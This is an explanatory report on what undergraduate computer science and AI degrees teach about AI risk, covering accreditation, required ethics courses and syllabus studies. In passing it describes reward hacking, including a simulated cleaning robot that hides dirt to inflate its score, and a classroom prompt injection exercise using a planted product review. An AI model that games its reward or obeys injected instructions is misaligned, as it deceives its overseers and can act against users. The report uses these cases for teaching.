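# What undergraduate computer science curricula teach about AI risk and whether it sticks

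## What counts as AI risk teaching and how its effects are measured

AI risk is harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems may cause through bias, failure, misuse, attack or loss of human control. Computer science students, who may later build such systems, study the subject in ethics courses, in security courses, in short sessions inside technical courses and, at some universities, in courses on AI safety. Their teachers hope that graduates will remember the material and act on it when a system is about to do harm. It is difficult to find out whether they do, because "AI risk" covers several subjects with different aims, and a lesson can succeed by one measure, such as student approval or test results, and fail by another.

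### Ethics, safety and security

AI ethics is the study of how people should build and use AI, including fairness, privacy and accountability. AI safety is technical and policy work to keep AI systems reliable, under human control and aligned with what people intend. AI security is work to protect AI systems from attack, and to protect other systems from attacks that use AI.

*Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes an ethics session in an introductory machine learning course at Harvard. Students discussed an employer whose hiring practices had a sound business rationale but produced outcomes that correlated with applicants' race. A model trained on such an employer's records will tend to repeat the pattern even without data on race, because details such as home address carry some of the same information. The class considered whether this was discrimination under two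 theories. Under an anti-classification theory, discrimination means sorting people by race, so a model that doesn't use race may be acceptable. The same model may be discriminatory under an anti-subordination theory, where the wrong is keeping a disadvantaged group down. Students also learned the mathematical result that several plausible definitions of fairness generally cannot all hold at once. They then had to design a hiring algorithm and defend choices that a more accurate model would not have settled.

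A common classroom example in AI safety is a system that games its reward. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher score. *Reward Hacking*, Hasegawa-Johnson's lecture for an AI course at the University of Illinois, describes programmers who wanted a red brick stacked on a blue one. They based the reward on the height of the red brick's bottom face, and the program learned to flip the brick upside down. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. DeepMind (2020) compared it to a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets the marks without learning the material.

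Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built an example small enough to check by hand. A simulated cleaning robot moves around 25 squares, four of them dirty, and its score is the number of squares that a sensor does not read as dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and the sensor reading is the same either way. A standard learning program trained on this score alone covered dirt twice and delivered none to the bin. The score rises whenever dirt disappears from the sensor, whether the robot has delivered it, hidden it, or picked it up and never unloaded it. When Osei added a penalty for hiding dirt or failing to unload it, and showed the program some examples of proper cleaning, it delivered two of the four pieces and hid none. Changing the scoring rule is not always the right fix, though.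 *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also counts as reward hacking cases where the rule is reasonable but the program finds a bug in its training environment, and the designers then have to fix the bug.

Prompt injection, unlike the cleaning robot example, involves an attacker. A language model takes in instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an attacker can hide a command in material the model will read. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) describes a course in which students try this attack on a practice review site. For example, an attacker might post a product review containing a command, which the site's chatbot would read and carry out when another shopper asked about the product.

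*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate attack. It illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to detect accidental errors. A checksum is useless against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new one, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. The two cases need different defences even if the damage to the message is identical, which is a good reason to teach safety and security separately.

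Safety and security overlap. Lin and colleagues pointed out that a hacker who takes over a self-driving car and crashes it has turned a security breach into a safety failure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes much of security in its definition of safety, describing a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) warns that the definitions used in the field are not equivalent. The number of "AI safety courses" therefore depends on which definition is used to count them.

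Ethics and safety overlap too. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) summed up the contrast as justice against control, with ethics researchers asking whose values a system serves and safety researchers asking whether it will stay within the goals people set. Both groups want to see inside opaque models, ethics researchers so that the people affected can understand a decision, and safety researchers so that they can audit how the models work. Both fields also study bias. Lin and colleagues called a medical system with embedded biases unsafe, while most teachers would put the same example in an ethics class.

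In the classroom, AI safety and AI ethics often differ in what students have to produce. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) uses "AI safety education" to mean teaching students to recognise common failures, plan simple tests for them and propose remedies. It separates this from AI ethics, which it treats as concerning values, norms and effects on society. On that view, debating whether a hiring model is unjust is ethics, while planning how to test the model for unequal error rates is safety.

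### Courses, modules and projects

A standalone course is devoted to ethics, safety or security, with its own syllabus and grade. It gives a teacher weeks to build up an argument or a technique, but it takes up a slot in the degree, and a department may have nobody qualified to teach it.

An embedded module is a session or assignment placed inside a technical course. In the Harvard programme, a philosopher (a doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow) and the course's regular teacher pick a topic already on the syllabus that raises an ethical problem. They prepare case studies for one or two class sessions, which the philosopher leads, and set an assignment. Grosz and colleagues chose this format after noticing in their own elective courses that even students who cared about ethics lost sight of it when absorbed in a technical design task. They hoped that meeting ethical questions in course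 after course would build a habit that a single separate course might not.

Computer science degrees are also crowded, and a module is easier to fit in because it replaces no existing course (*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, 2022). Modules usually take a single class session or less, according to Dougherty's *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), which proposes a fifteen-minute discussion after the proof of Rice's theorem. The theorem establishes that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Students would then look for commercial products whose advertised guarantees would require such a program.

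In a hands-on project, students build, test or attack something, as in the practice attack on the review site. A project does not have to involve programming. In the course that Tan and colleagues taught, teams wrote a plan that named a risk, the people it could harm, the tests they would run, what would count as success, and a remedy. A project can be part of a standalone course or an embedded module, so "project" describes what students do, and the other two terms describe where the teaching sits in the degree. If a fourteen-week course with a project changes students more than a one-hour module does, the extra time alone may explain the difference.

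### Kirkpatrick's four levels

In 1959, Donald Kirkpatrick developed a widely used four-level scheme for evaluating training, according to the University of San Diego's *The Kirkpatrick Training Evaluation Model*. A hypothetical student, Nadia, helps show how the levels differ. She takes a two-session module on unsafe deployment, which means releasing an AI system into a setting where nobody has tested it. Three years later, she works for a company that is about to sell a hospital a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Her colleagues have tested it only on records from a different hospital, where the patients were younger. The definitions in the table paraphrase those in Kirkpatrick Partners' *The New World Kirkpatrick Model* (2024).

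| Level | Definition | Nadia's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaction | Participants find the training favourable, engaging and relevant to their jobs | She gives the module five out of five on the course feedback form |
| Learning | Participants acquire the intended knowledge, skills, attitude, confidence and commitment | After the module she can list the checks a team should run before release; before it, she could not |
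| Behaviour | Participants apply what they learned when they are back on the job | She notices the gap in testing and asks her manager for a trial on the new hospital's records |
| Results | The outcomes that the training aimed at occur | The trial shows that the program ranks older patients too low, and the company fixes it before anyone comes to harm |

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, since a student could enjoy the module without learning anything from it. A student who dislikes the module may still remember it for years.

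The learning level includes test scores and self-efficacy, which is a person's belief that they can do a task, such as recognising and handling an ethical problem. Researchers usually measure self-efficacy by asking students how confident they are. Students can become more confident without becoming more able, so a rise in confidence and a rise in test scores are different findings, even though both belong to this level.

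Kirkpatrick's scheme suits employees who return to their jobs after a day of training. Undergraduates usually have no such job, and the chance to apply a lesson may come years later, at an employer the university knows nothing about. This helps to explain why evidence about behaviour is so scarce for AI risk teaching. Results are even harder to trace to a course. Kirkpatrick Partners' definition attributes them to the training together with the "support and accountability" around it, and Nadia's manager could refuse the trial, or the trial could go ahead and find nothing wrong. In either case, the module would have changed what she did without preventing any harm.

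### Retention and transfer

Retention is how much of a change in knowledge, attitude or skill remains after a delay. Transfer is using what was learned in a course in a different setting, such as a job. If Nadia's university sends her the module's test again after a year and she scores as well as before, she has retained the material. She might still not transfer it by recognising the hospital program as an example of what the module covered.

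Transfer can happen within days. A student who hears about unsafe deployment on Monday and uses the idea in a different course on Thursday has transferred it. It can also happen without perfect retention. Nadia may have forgotten every heading on the checklist and still ask which patients the test records came from. A follow-up survey that repeats the original questions measures only retention. To measure transfer, researchers have to change the setting, ideally to one where nobody reminds participants of the course.

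### Noticing, judging, intending and acting

The psychologist James Rest divided moral conduct into four components, all of which have to go right even within a single episode at work. In *Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Development*, Pappas and Berne (2026) labelled them for engineers as ethical sensitivity, prescriptive reasoning, ethical motivation and ethical behaviour.

Sensitivity is noticing that there is a moral question. *Learning ethical sensitivity through authentic legal experience* defines it as seeing that one's actions may affect others and who might be harmed, and treats it as separate from judgment but necessary for it. Nadia could read "tested at one site" in the documentation and not notice a problem. If she does notice, she still has to judge what would be right, and she might wrongly conclude that a warning in the user manual is enough. If she correctly judges that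 the release should wait, she also has to want to do something about it more than she wants to meet the deadline or please her manager. Rest called this motivation, and surveys usually try to measure it by asking people what they intend to do. Even if she intends to act, she may stay silent in the meeting because she cannot find the words or does not know whom to tell.

Pappas and Berne stressed Rest's view that competence in one component does not guarantee competence in another. They argued that engineering courses have concentrated on awareness and reasoning and done much less for motivation and action. To help students speak up, they propose starting from a case where the right course is already clear, then having students script and rehearse how to raise it with someone more senior.

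Sources differ on how literally to take the order of the components. *The emerging trends of healthcare professions' ethics education in recent 10 years* presents them as a sequence, but says all four must work together. Pappas and Berne put more weight on how they interact. On either reading, the four outcomes are distinct, and each needs its own kind of measurement. To measure noticing, researchers can give students a project description that contains an unmarked problem and see who brings it up. A student who reads "identify the ethical issue in this case" already knows there is one to find, so the answer is better evidence of judgment than of noticing. Researchers can easily ask about intention, but they have to observe action or reconstruct it from records, and even a realistic role-play is only a substitute for a workplace with real consequences. Pappas and Berne accepted this limit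 in their own evaluation, which tested "tractability, not transfer" by using students' confidence, intentions and performance in scenarios.

### Reading the numbers

Studies of teaching often report an effect size, which puts results from different tests on a common scale. The usual one, written d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average:

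d = (average of trained group − average of untrained group) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose untrained students average 60 points on a test of deployment risks and trained students average 65, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. Then d = 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 69% of untrained students score below 65, so the average trained student is at about the 69th percentile of the untrained group. The groups still overlap a great deal, and a randomly chosen trained student would outscore a randomly chosen untrained student only about 64% of the time. If the standard deviation were 20, the same five-point difference would give d = 0.25 and put the average trained student at about the 60th percentile.

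An effect size does not show what caused a difference. Without a control group of comparable people who did not receive the teaching, a gain between the start and end of term includes whatever else students learned in those weeks. Effect sizes also depend on the outcome measured, so a d of 0.5 on a confidence questionnaire does not imply a d of 0.5 in behaviour at work.

Three sources of error are common in this field. The first is selection effects, which arise when students who choose a course, or are chosen for it, differ from those who don't take it. Students who sign up for an AI safety elective probably worried about AI more than their classmates before it began, so the teaching may not have caused any of the difference between the two groups afterwards.

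Socially desirable answers are answers people give because they sound good. A student who has just attended a session on speaking up knows the lecturer hopes for a "yes" to the survey question "Would you report this risk?"

Losing participants at follow-up can create a false change or hide a real one if the people who drop out differ from those who stay. If half a class rates its confidence at 4 and the other half at 2, the average is 3. If only the confident half answers a year later, the average rises to 4 even when no student's rating has changed.

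## Curriculum guidelines, accreditation and degree requirements

A required ethics course reaches students who would never choose one, so it matters who sets the requirements for a computing degree. The computer science department normally drafts them, and its university approves them. Professional societies try to influence departments by publishing model curricula, which departments can ignore. Accreditors have more leverage because they can withhold accreditation that a department wants.

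### The CS2023 guidelines

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, published its first model curriculum for computer science in 1968. The latest edition, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024), is a joint project of ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and, for the first time, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It lists the topics that every graduate should know, called the CS Core, and estimates that teaching them takes 270 classroom hours, or just under seven courses at about 40 hours each. Kumar, Raj and colleagues revised the list after surveying 182 computer science educators on whether every graduate must know each topic.

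AI gets 12 of the 270 hours (4.4%), security gets 6, and the "Society, Ethics, and the Profession" area gets 18. Mathematics and statistics get 55. Students would spend more than 6 hours on security, because the security chapter also relies on about 28 core hours from other areas. However, some of those hours cover background, such as the mathematics behind encryption.

The ethics chapter covers a lot besides AI, including intellectual property, communication, sustainability and the history of computing. It has 18 hours, only two more than the 2001 guidelines gave their chapter on *Social, Ethical, and Professional Issues*, which spent two hours on the risks and liabilities of safety-critical systems. The bigger change is that most of the 16 other knowledge areas in the published version have their own ethics unit. *Strategies for Operationalizing the CS2023 Society-Ethics-Profession Recommendations*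 (2024) describes a plan to put one in all 16.

In the AI chapter, that unit is "Applications and Societal Impact", which takes three of the 12 hours. Students should study at least one use of AI in a field such as medicine, looking at bias in the data, the algorithm and the evaluation. They should also learn the uses and shortcomings of image generators and large language models, and get an overview of ethics, fairness, explainability, privacy, sustainability, regulation and "human autonomy and oversight". This is a lot for three hours. The four core hours on machine learning also include some material on bias and unintended consequences.

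"Human autonomy and oversight" is the closest the unit comes to AI safety, and its topic list includes neither "AI safety" nor "alignment". More of what safety researchers work on appears outside the CS Core. CS2023 has a second tier, the KA Core, for students who go deeper into a particular knowledge area. It includes an overview of reinforcement learning methods, the technique behind the simulated robot that hid dirt under a rug, and, in the security chapter, repeatable tests and independent certification of AI systems. "Human oversight and control" of robots is in a third tier, which has no recommended hours. A department could therefore teach the whole CS Core without explaining how an AI system comes to pursue the wrong goal.

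AI security gets slightly more coverage. The CS Core includes the ways AI helps both attackers and defenders, and "SQL injection and other injection attacks", under which a teacher could cover prompt injection.

Kumar and colleagues expected the AI material to date quickly and told teachers to check for new developments and decide whether to add them. They gave ChatGPT and Bard as examples of language models "as of 2023". It is unclear how closely departments follow the rest of the guidelines. In *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) found no documentation of any university applying the guidelines to its curriculum as a whole. Other countries have their own model curricula, and Kumar and colleagues mention those of the All India Council for Technical Education and China's Ministry of Education.

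### What accreditors require

ABET is a US organisation that accredits computing and engineering degrees. For reviews in 2026–27, a department must show that its computing degree meets ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025). By graduation, students must be able to "make informed judgments in computing practice based on legal and ethical principles". The curriculum must cover security, privacy and the "local and global impacts of computing solutions on individuals, organizations, and society".

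ABET's criteria "specify topics, but do not prescribe specific courses". They set no minimum time for ethics, although they require a computer science degree to include at least 40 semester credit hours of computer science and 15 of mathematics and statistics. The required computer science topics include algorithms, operating systems and networking, but not AI. An accredited degree could meet the ethics criteria with lessons on privacy law and software piracy and never discuss AI. Data science degrees, however, must cover algorithmic fairness.

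CSAB, the ABET member society that leads on computer science degrees, took on the same role for AI degrees in October 2024. ABET's draft criteria for degrees in AI and machine learning require at least 42 credit hours of AI coursework and list "Ethics and responsible AI" as one of seven fundamental topics. ABET's computing commission approved criteria for these degrees in July 2026. CSAB (2026) expected the final vote on 6 November 2026 and expected the criteria to take effect in fall 2027.

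The commission also proposed adding the responsible use of AI to the topics required in every accredited computing degree, with a final decision due in fall 2027, according to a separate notice from CSAB (2026). "Responsible use" could mean anything from disclosing a chatbot's help with homework to testing a model before release, so the effect of the change will depend largely on how departments and reviewers interpret the term.

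BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, accredits computing degrees in the United Kingdom and expects them to cover legal, social, ethical and professional issues.

### How many degrees require an ethics course

In *Do I Have to Take This Class?*, Weichert, Kim and colleagues (2025) checked the published requirements of 250 bachelor's degrees in 33 countries. They took 148 universities from the top 200 for computer science in the QS World University Rankings and added 102 other US research universities. They counted a course only if it focused mainly on the ethical, legal, policy or social implications of computing. This excluded ethics lectures in machine learning courses and general ethics courses with no focus on computing.

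A third of the degrees required such a course, and almost half of the departments offered none. The rest offered one as an elective or as one of several ways to meet a named requirement.

| Status of a computing ethics course | US public (106) | US private (39) | Outside the US (105) | All (250) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required | 45% | 26% | 24% | 33% |
| One option for a named requirement | 6% | 15% | 2% | 6% |
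| Elective | 14% | 23% | 12% | 15% |
| Not offered | 35% | 36% | 62% | 46% |

Public and private universities in the US are about equally likely to offer a course, but public ones are much more likely to require it. The figure for private universities comes from only 39 schools, 10 of which had a requirement, so a few rule changes would shift it noticeably.

Most departments outside the US offered nothing. Weichert and colleagues suggest this is because many of these degrees last three years instead of four and leave students little choice of courses, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Their sample contains few universities in Asia, Africa and South America, partly because they could only use requirements published in English.

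Higher-ranked departments were, if anything, less likely to offer a course. Of the 26 US universities in the QS top 100, 14 offered none, compared with 5 of the 17 ranked between 100 and 200. With so few universities, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Most US colleges are not research universities, so Barkhuff and Zegura (2026), in *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, drew a random sample of 100 from all four-year computer science degrees at public and non-profit private institutions in the US. They found that 55% of the degrees required ethics teaching, in a standalone course or within another required course. The margin of error is about ten percentage points in either direction.

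In Weichert and colleagues' data, 58 of the 145 US universities (40%) required a standalone course. Counting embedded teaching probably explains some of the gap between 40% and 55%, but I would not attribute all of it to that, because the two samples contain different kinds of institution.

Barkhuff and Zegura also identify ABET accreditation as a major reason departments require ethics. Its effect may be smaller than it appears, since departments that already value professional training may be more likely to seek accreditation.

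### Degrees in AI

Students who major in AI are the most likely to build AI systems, so their departments might have more reason to require ethics. Muzny and colleagues searched the websites of 569 US institutions, which produced 86% of the country's computer science graduates in 2023. They used a language model to find and sort the pages, and people checked the results. By April 2026 they had found 73 AI majors, up from 62 at the end of January, and 89 AI minors. They analysed the 66 majors and 87 minors that had complete requirements online.

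Of the 66 majors, 92% require a general AI course, 77% require a machine learning course, and all require at least one of the two. Only 25 (37.9%) require a course on AI ethics, which is close to the figures for deep learning and natural language processing, each required by slightly more than a third of majors. Departments seem to treat AI ethics like a technical specialism, which most do not require.

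The share is also close to the 40% of US universities in Weichert and colleagues' sample that required a computing ethics course. The samples and definitions differ, but there is no sign here that AI majors are more likely than computer science majors to be required to take an ethics course.

Among the minors, 78.2% require a general AI course and 24.1% require AI ethics. But the average minor is about 19 credits, compared with 65 for a major, so it has less room for required courses. Of the 87 minors, 59 have only one compulsory course. Requiring ethics in one of those would mean either dropping the technical course or giving students less choice.

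These figures cover only programmes run by computing departments, and the ethics category includes only courses specifically about AI, so a major that requires a broader computing ethics course might not count. AI majors are still a small part of computing education. Muzny and colleagues cite a Stanford report that found only 104 students graduated with AI bachelor's degrees in the US in 2023. The number has presumably grown with the number of programmes, but the rules for ordinary computer science degrees still affect far more students.

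### Why accredited degrees can lack an ethics course

ABET requires accredited degrees to cover ethics, but many degrees have no required ethics course. Suppose Nadia's university, from the earlier example, wants accreditation. It adds a lecture on automation and jobs to the first-year programming course and teaches privacy law in the databases course. Students also have to write about who their software might harm in their final-year projects. The department gives ABET the marked reports as evidence that its students can make ethical judgments. Reviewers could accept this, because ABET asks for topics and outcomes. Weichert and colleagues would record the same degree as offering no ethics course.

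A department can also rely on courses taught elsewhere in the university. Weichert and colleagues cite Singapore Management University, where all students take "Ethics & Social Responsibility" as part of the core curriculum. ABET can consider such a course, but Weichert and colleagues leave it out of their count because it is too general. They doubt that general engineering ethics courses prepare computer science students for the problems that AI raises.

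Some of the 250 universities may lack ABET accreditation, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Weichert and colleagues describe Michael Quinn's 2006 survey of 50 accredited US computer science degrees. Of these, 55% required an ethics course taught by the department, and another 15% required one from outside it. The remaining 30% or so required no ethics course. The survey is old and leaned towards smaller public universities, so the current share could be quite different.

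CS2023 also allows departments to spread ethics teaching across courses. Weichert and colleagues summarise its advice as a combination of standalone courses, ethics teaching inside technical courses, and final-year projects. The 18 core hours on society, ethics and the profession would fill less than half of a 40-hour course. Kumar and colleagues advise teachers to combine the ethics of AI with the technical material where possible. *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing* (2025) gives examples of how to teach and assess the ethics topics across a range of computing courses. A department that taught ethics only inside technical courses could cover all 18 hours and still be listed as "not offered" in the table.

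Weichert and colleagues ask whether ABET should add an explicit ethics requirement to its curriculum rules, alongside those for algorithms and programming languages. One argument for doing so is that an ethics lesson within another course, such as a lecture on bias, can disappear when a new teacher takes over, and nobody reading the degree requirements would notice. Some teachers are also reluctant to teach ethics. In a survey of nearly 140 computing educators by Smith and colleagues, which Weichert and colleagues cite, 40% agreed that ethics takes students' attention away from core computing courses.

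Departments may lack the time and staff to teach a full course, which is an argument against requiring one. A survey by Stavrakakis and colleagues covered 61 universities in 23 European countries, and 36% taught no computer ethics in any form. Of those, 73% cited a lack of time, 73% a lack of available staff and 50% a lack of expertise. A requirement would not supply qualified teachers, and a department might give the course to whoever was free.

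A count of required courses also doesn't show how many students take the electives or what any of the courses cover. Johns Hopkins requires a course called "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Automation", while King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia requires "Professional Computing Issues". Both count as required ethics courses, although the second might spend very little time on AI. Researchers have to read the syllabi to find out.

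## Studies of AI ethics syllabi

In a syllabus analysis, researchers collect syllabi from dozens or even thousands of courses and sort the listed topics, goals, readings and assignments into categories. This lets them compare what the courses plan to teach, but the results depend heavily on which syllabi they find and how they categorize the contents.

### How a syllabus analysis works

Researchers can rarely draw a random sample, because many universities do not publish their syllabi. Instead, they may use a list to which teachers have added their own courses, search the web, or go through the websites of highly ranked universities. Teachers who volunteer a syllabus probably care more about the subject than those who don't. A search for "AI ethics syllabus" will miss a machine learning course that spends one session on bias.

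Researchers then code each document by labeling its topics or goals. Some take their labels from an existing framework, while others develop them from a batch of syllabi. They define the labels in a codebook. For example, a syllabus entry such as "Week 6: Who is liable when a self-driving car crashes?" could count as law, robots or responsibility, so the codebook must specify which labels apply.

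Ideally, a second person codes the same material without seeing the first person's choices, and the researchers report how often the two agree. A high figure can be misleading because coders agree partly by chance. If two coders each labelled 80% of topics "social" and the rest "environmental" at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Some teams instead discuss their disagreements until they reach consensus. This catches careless mistakes, but it doesn't show whether a different team would have coded the syllabi the same way.

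### Early studies of US courses

Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2020), in *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?*, analysed 115 syllabi from a public list that teachers had compiled online. Most of the courses were in the US, and they covered technology ethics in general, with AI as one subject among several. Dougherty reports that the most common topics were law and policy, privacy and surveillance, and the social implications of AI and data science, and that the collection includes no courses on the theory of computing. According to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), most of the syllabi aimed to teach students to recognise ethical issues, evaluate them and make reasoned arguments. Of Rest's four components, these goals concern noticing and judging more than intending or acting.

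*More Than “If Time Allows”* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020), by the same three researchers, analysed 31 ethics courses devoted to AI at 22 US universities. Some of the courses came from the same list as the earlier analysis. Many covered technologies such as autonomous weapons, which the researchers counted under automation and robots.

Bias was the most common topic in the 31 courses, appearing in 87%, followed by automation and robots (71%) and law and policy (55%). Only eight courses (26%) covered what Garrett and colleagues classed as the future of AI, which included superintelligence, the future of work and the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which technological change outruns human control. Some teachers covered AI as a threat to human existence under philosophy instead, so the share that touched on extreme risks may have been higher. Garrett and colleagues warned that the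 percentages are a weak guide to each topic's importance and that their categories overlap. A class on facial recognition, for example, might appear under privacy, bias or law.

All these courses were about ethics, so they show little about what students learn if they never take one. To address this, Garrett and colleagues used a review by Saltz and colleagues of AI, machine learning and data science courses at 20 top-ranked US computer science departments. Only 12% of the technical courses mentioned anything related to ethics, even though the reviewers counted generously. Among those that did, bias, fairness and privacy were by far the most common topics. The review covered only elite departments and predates ChatGPT, but it started from everything they taught about AI rather than from a list of courses that teachers chose to share.

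### Differences between departments

Javed, Nasir and colleagues (2022), in *Get out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education*, compared AI ethics courses from different departments, such as computer science, philosophy and law, using 166 syllabi from 105 universities. They started with the same crowdsourced list, which had grown to 259 courses by January 2021, and kept the 123 that had a public syllabus in English and contained terms such as "AI" or "data science". They then added 43 courses from regions the list covered poorly, but 116 of the 166 were still in North America.

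The researchers used topic modelling rather than coding the syllabi by hand. This statistical method finds groups of words that tend to appear together. If "bias", "law" and "security" often occur in the same syllabi, the program may put them in one topic. It treats each syllabus as a mixture of topics and estimates the proportions. The program does not name the topics, so two experts inspected the 15 most probable words in each topic and the syllabi it came from, then chose a label.

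The program found ten topics. Javed and colleagues set aside the five administrative ones, which had words such as "grade" and "plagiarism". The table shows each remaining topic's average share of the non-administrative content.

| Department (courses) | Media and society | Philosophy | Responsibility | Data security | Applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer science (71) | 16% | 19% | 23% | 21% | 21% |
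| Humanities (62) | 31% | 18% | 20% | 13% | 18% |
| Law (5) | 9% | 17% | 15% | 45% | 15% |
| Two or more departments (28) | 17% | 31% | 14% | 15% | 22% |

Humanities departments gave the most space to media and society. Law departments gave the most to data security, a label that also covers data regulation and discrimination, but the law figures come from only five courses, all in North America. Computer science departments spread their attention fairly evenly across topics.

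Javed and colleagues also counted verbs associated with different kinds of learning, such as "list" for remembering and "design" for creating. They summarised the pattern in a short version published in 2023 as "Build, Assess, Govern". Computer science courses teach students to build systems responsibly, joint courses teach them to assess systems, and humanities and law courses teach them to understand the rules and social effects. They argued that this leaves engineers knowing little about whether a system is lawful or good for society, lawyers with little practice in weighing its risks against its benefits, and social scientists knowing little about how it works.

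The data support a milder version of this claim. Computer science syllabi did use more "creating" verbs than the others, but the differences between departments were modest, and a verb count doesn't show whether students are designing a fair algorithm or a poster. The even spread of topics in computer science courses also fits poorly with the idea of a silo. The stronger evidence of a problem may be that the teaching methods in the syllabi often didn't match the stated goals. For example, a course might promise to teach students to create something but list only lectures and tests.

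None of the five topics is AI safety. Some courses may still have taught it, because a subject that takes up only a week or two will not show up in a model with five broad topics. The main words in the philosophy topic include "robot", "machine" and "future", so that topic could cover discussions of machines that escape human control.

A course can also cover fairness without addressing why some groups are worse off to begin with. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) examines how 24 syllabi from 16 US institutions handle this question. It defines justice as giving people what they need in view of the barriers they face, and helping to remove those barriers. In a fairness lesson on a lending algorithm, students might compare approval rates between groups, while in a justice lesson they might also ask why one group has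 less wealth and whether its members had any say in the design.

Seven people developed a scoring guide with 20 criteria, each marked from 0 (not evident) to 3 (fully evident). The criteria cover both content, such as whether the course names possible harms, and teaching, such as the variety of assignments. Andrews and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, score every syllabus four times, in the roles of instructor, head of department, internal reviewer and external reviewer.

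The syllabi scored well on acknowledging harms and ways to reduce bias, but poorly on the clarity of their course goals. Fairness, ethics and social impact were the most common themes. Justice was among the least common, though it appeared in some form in 11 of the 18 graduate courses and 3 of the 6 undergraduate ones. Graduate courses scored higher on most criteria, but six undergraduate syllabi are too few for a general comparison.

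The scoring method is also a weakness, because all four "reviewers" were the same model with different prompts. The model gave lower marks when prompted as a head of department than as an instructor, which Andrews and colleagues took as a sign that real administrators may overlook justice-oriented teaching. This difference reflects how the model responds to a job title and is little evidence about actual heads of department. When asked for simple counts, the model reported more syllabi than the researchers had given it, so they checked the published counts by hand. A discrepancy remains, as they report ethics as a focus of two of the six undergraduate courses (a third) and as a topic in 50% of them.

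### How much time Indian courses give to AI ethics

Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025), in *AI Ethics Education in India*, collected every syllabus they could find online, not just those for ethics courses, for degrees in AI, computer science and related fields at India's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions. The syllabi covered 3,395 courses as of June 2025. Two researchers read the topics and learning goals, looking for explicit mentions of AI ethics and for related themes such as fairness, privacy, safety and effects on society, and then checked each other's work.

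Only 75 courses, or 2.21%, had any substantive AI ethics content. Of those, 60% (45) covered it in one session, 20% (15) in two, and 13% in a week, meaning three to five sessions. The other 7%, or about five courses, were entirely about AI ethics. Most of the 75 were technical courses on subjects such as machine learning or robotics, and 92% were for undergraduates.

| Topic | Share of the 75 courses |
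| --- | --- |
| Privacy, law and the handling of data | 42% |
| Responsibility for AI failures, and oversight | 32% |
| Ethical theories and moral dilemmas | 24% |
| How people and AI systems work together | 24% |
| Bias and fairness in algorithms | 18% |
| AI safety and robustness | 16% |
| Problems particular to generative AI | 11% |
| Justice and effects on society | 8% |

Safety and robustness appeared in 12 of the 75 courses (16%), or roughly 0.4% of all 3,395. This topic included safe reinforcement learning, which aims to stop a program from doing damage while it learns, and robustness to inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model. The generative AI topic, found in about eight courses, also included some safety and security material, such as prompt injection and systems whose values don't match those of their users. Even if no course covered both topics, the total would be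 about 20 courses, or 0.6% of the 3,395.

These percentages sound worse than they are, because many of the 3,395 courses are on subjects such as databases or computer networks, where nobody would expect to find AI ethics. If only one course in a 40-course degree had a session on AI ethics, and that course was compulsory, every student would attend the session, but only 2.5% of the courses would count. The 75 courses were spread across 22 universities. To find out how many students they reach, researchers would need to know which of them are compulsory and how many people take each one.

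The details of the 75 courses are more worrying than the 2.21% figure. More than 90% listed no reading specifically on AI ethics and relied on general AI or machine learning textbooks. None listed an assignment or exam specifically on the subject. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that a general exam might include an ethics question, but most of the syllabi gave no indication that ethics counted toward the grade.

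The sample could be unrepresentative in either direction. Fewer than half of the 100 institutions had detailed course information on their websites, and Mittal and colleagues suspect they oversampled teachers who are comfortable sharing their materials. They also excluded lower-ranked colleges, which teach many of India's computing students.

### Future AI in recent syllabi

*Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (Hooper, 2026) examines 24 AI ethics syllabi from 2023 to 2025, after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had given teachers reason to revise their courses. Hooper searched Google for "AI ethics course", "AI ethics syllabus" and "AI ethics curriculum", went through the first ten pages of results for each phrase, and kept sufficiently detailed syllabi from accredited universities.

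Hooper sorted the topics into four categories from a framework by Tuovinen and Rohunen, counting each topic once per syllabus. This produced 285 codes.

| Category | What it covers | Codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeless Foundations | Established ideas, such as utilitarianism or definitions of AI | 56 (20%) |
| Practical Guidance | Principles and guidelines, such as fairness or a checklist for responsible AI | 93 (33%) |
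| Here and Now | Present and near-future applications and their problems, such as predictive policing | 127 (45%) |
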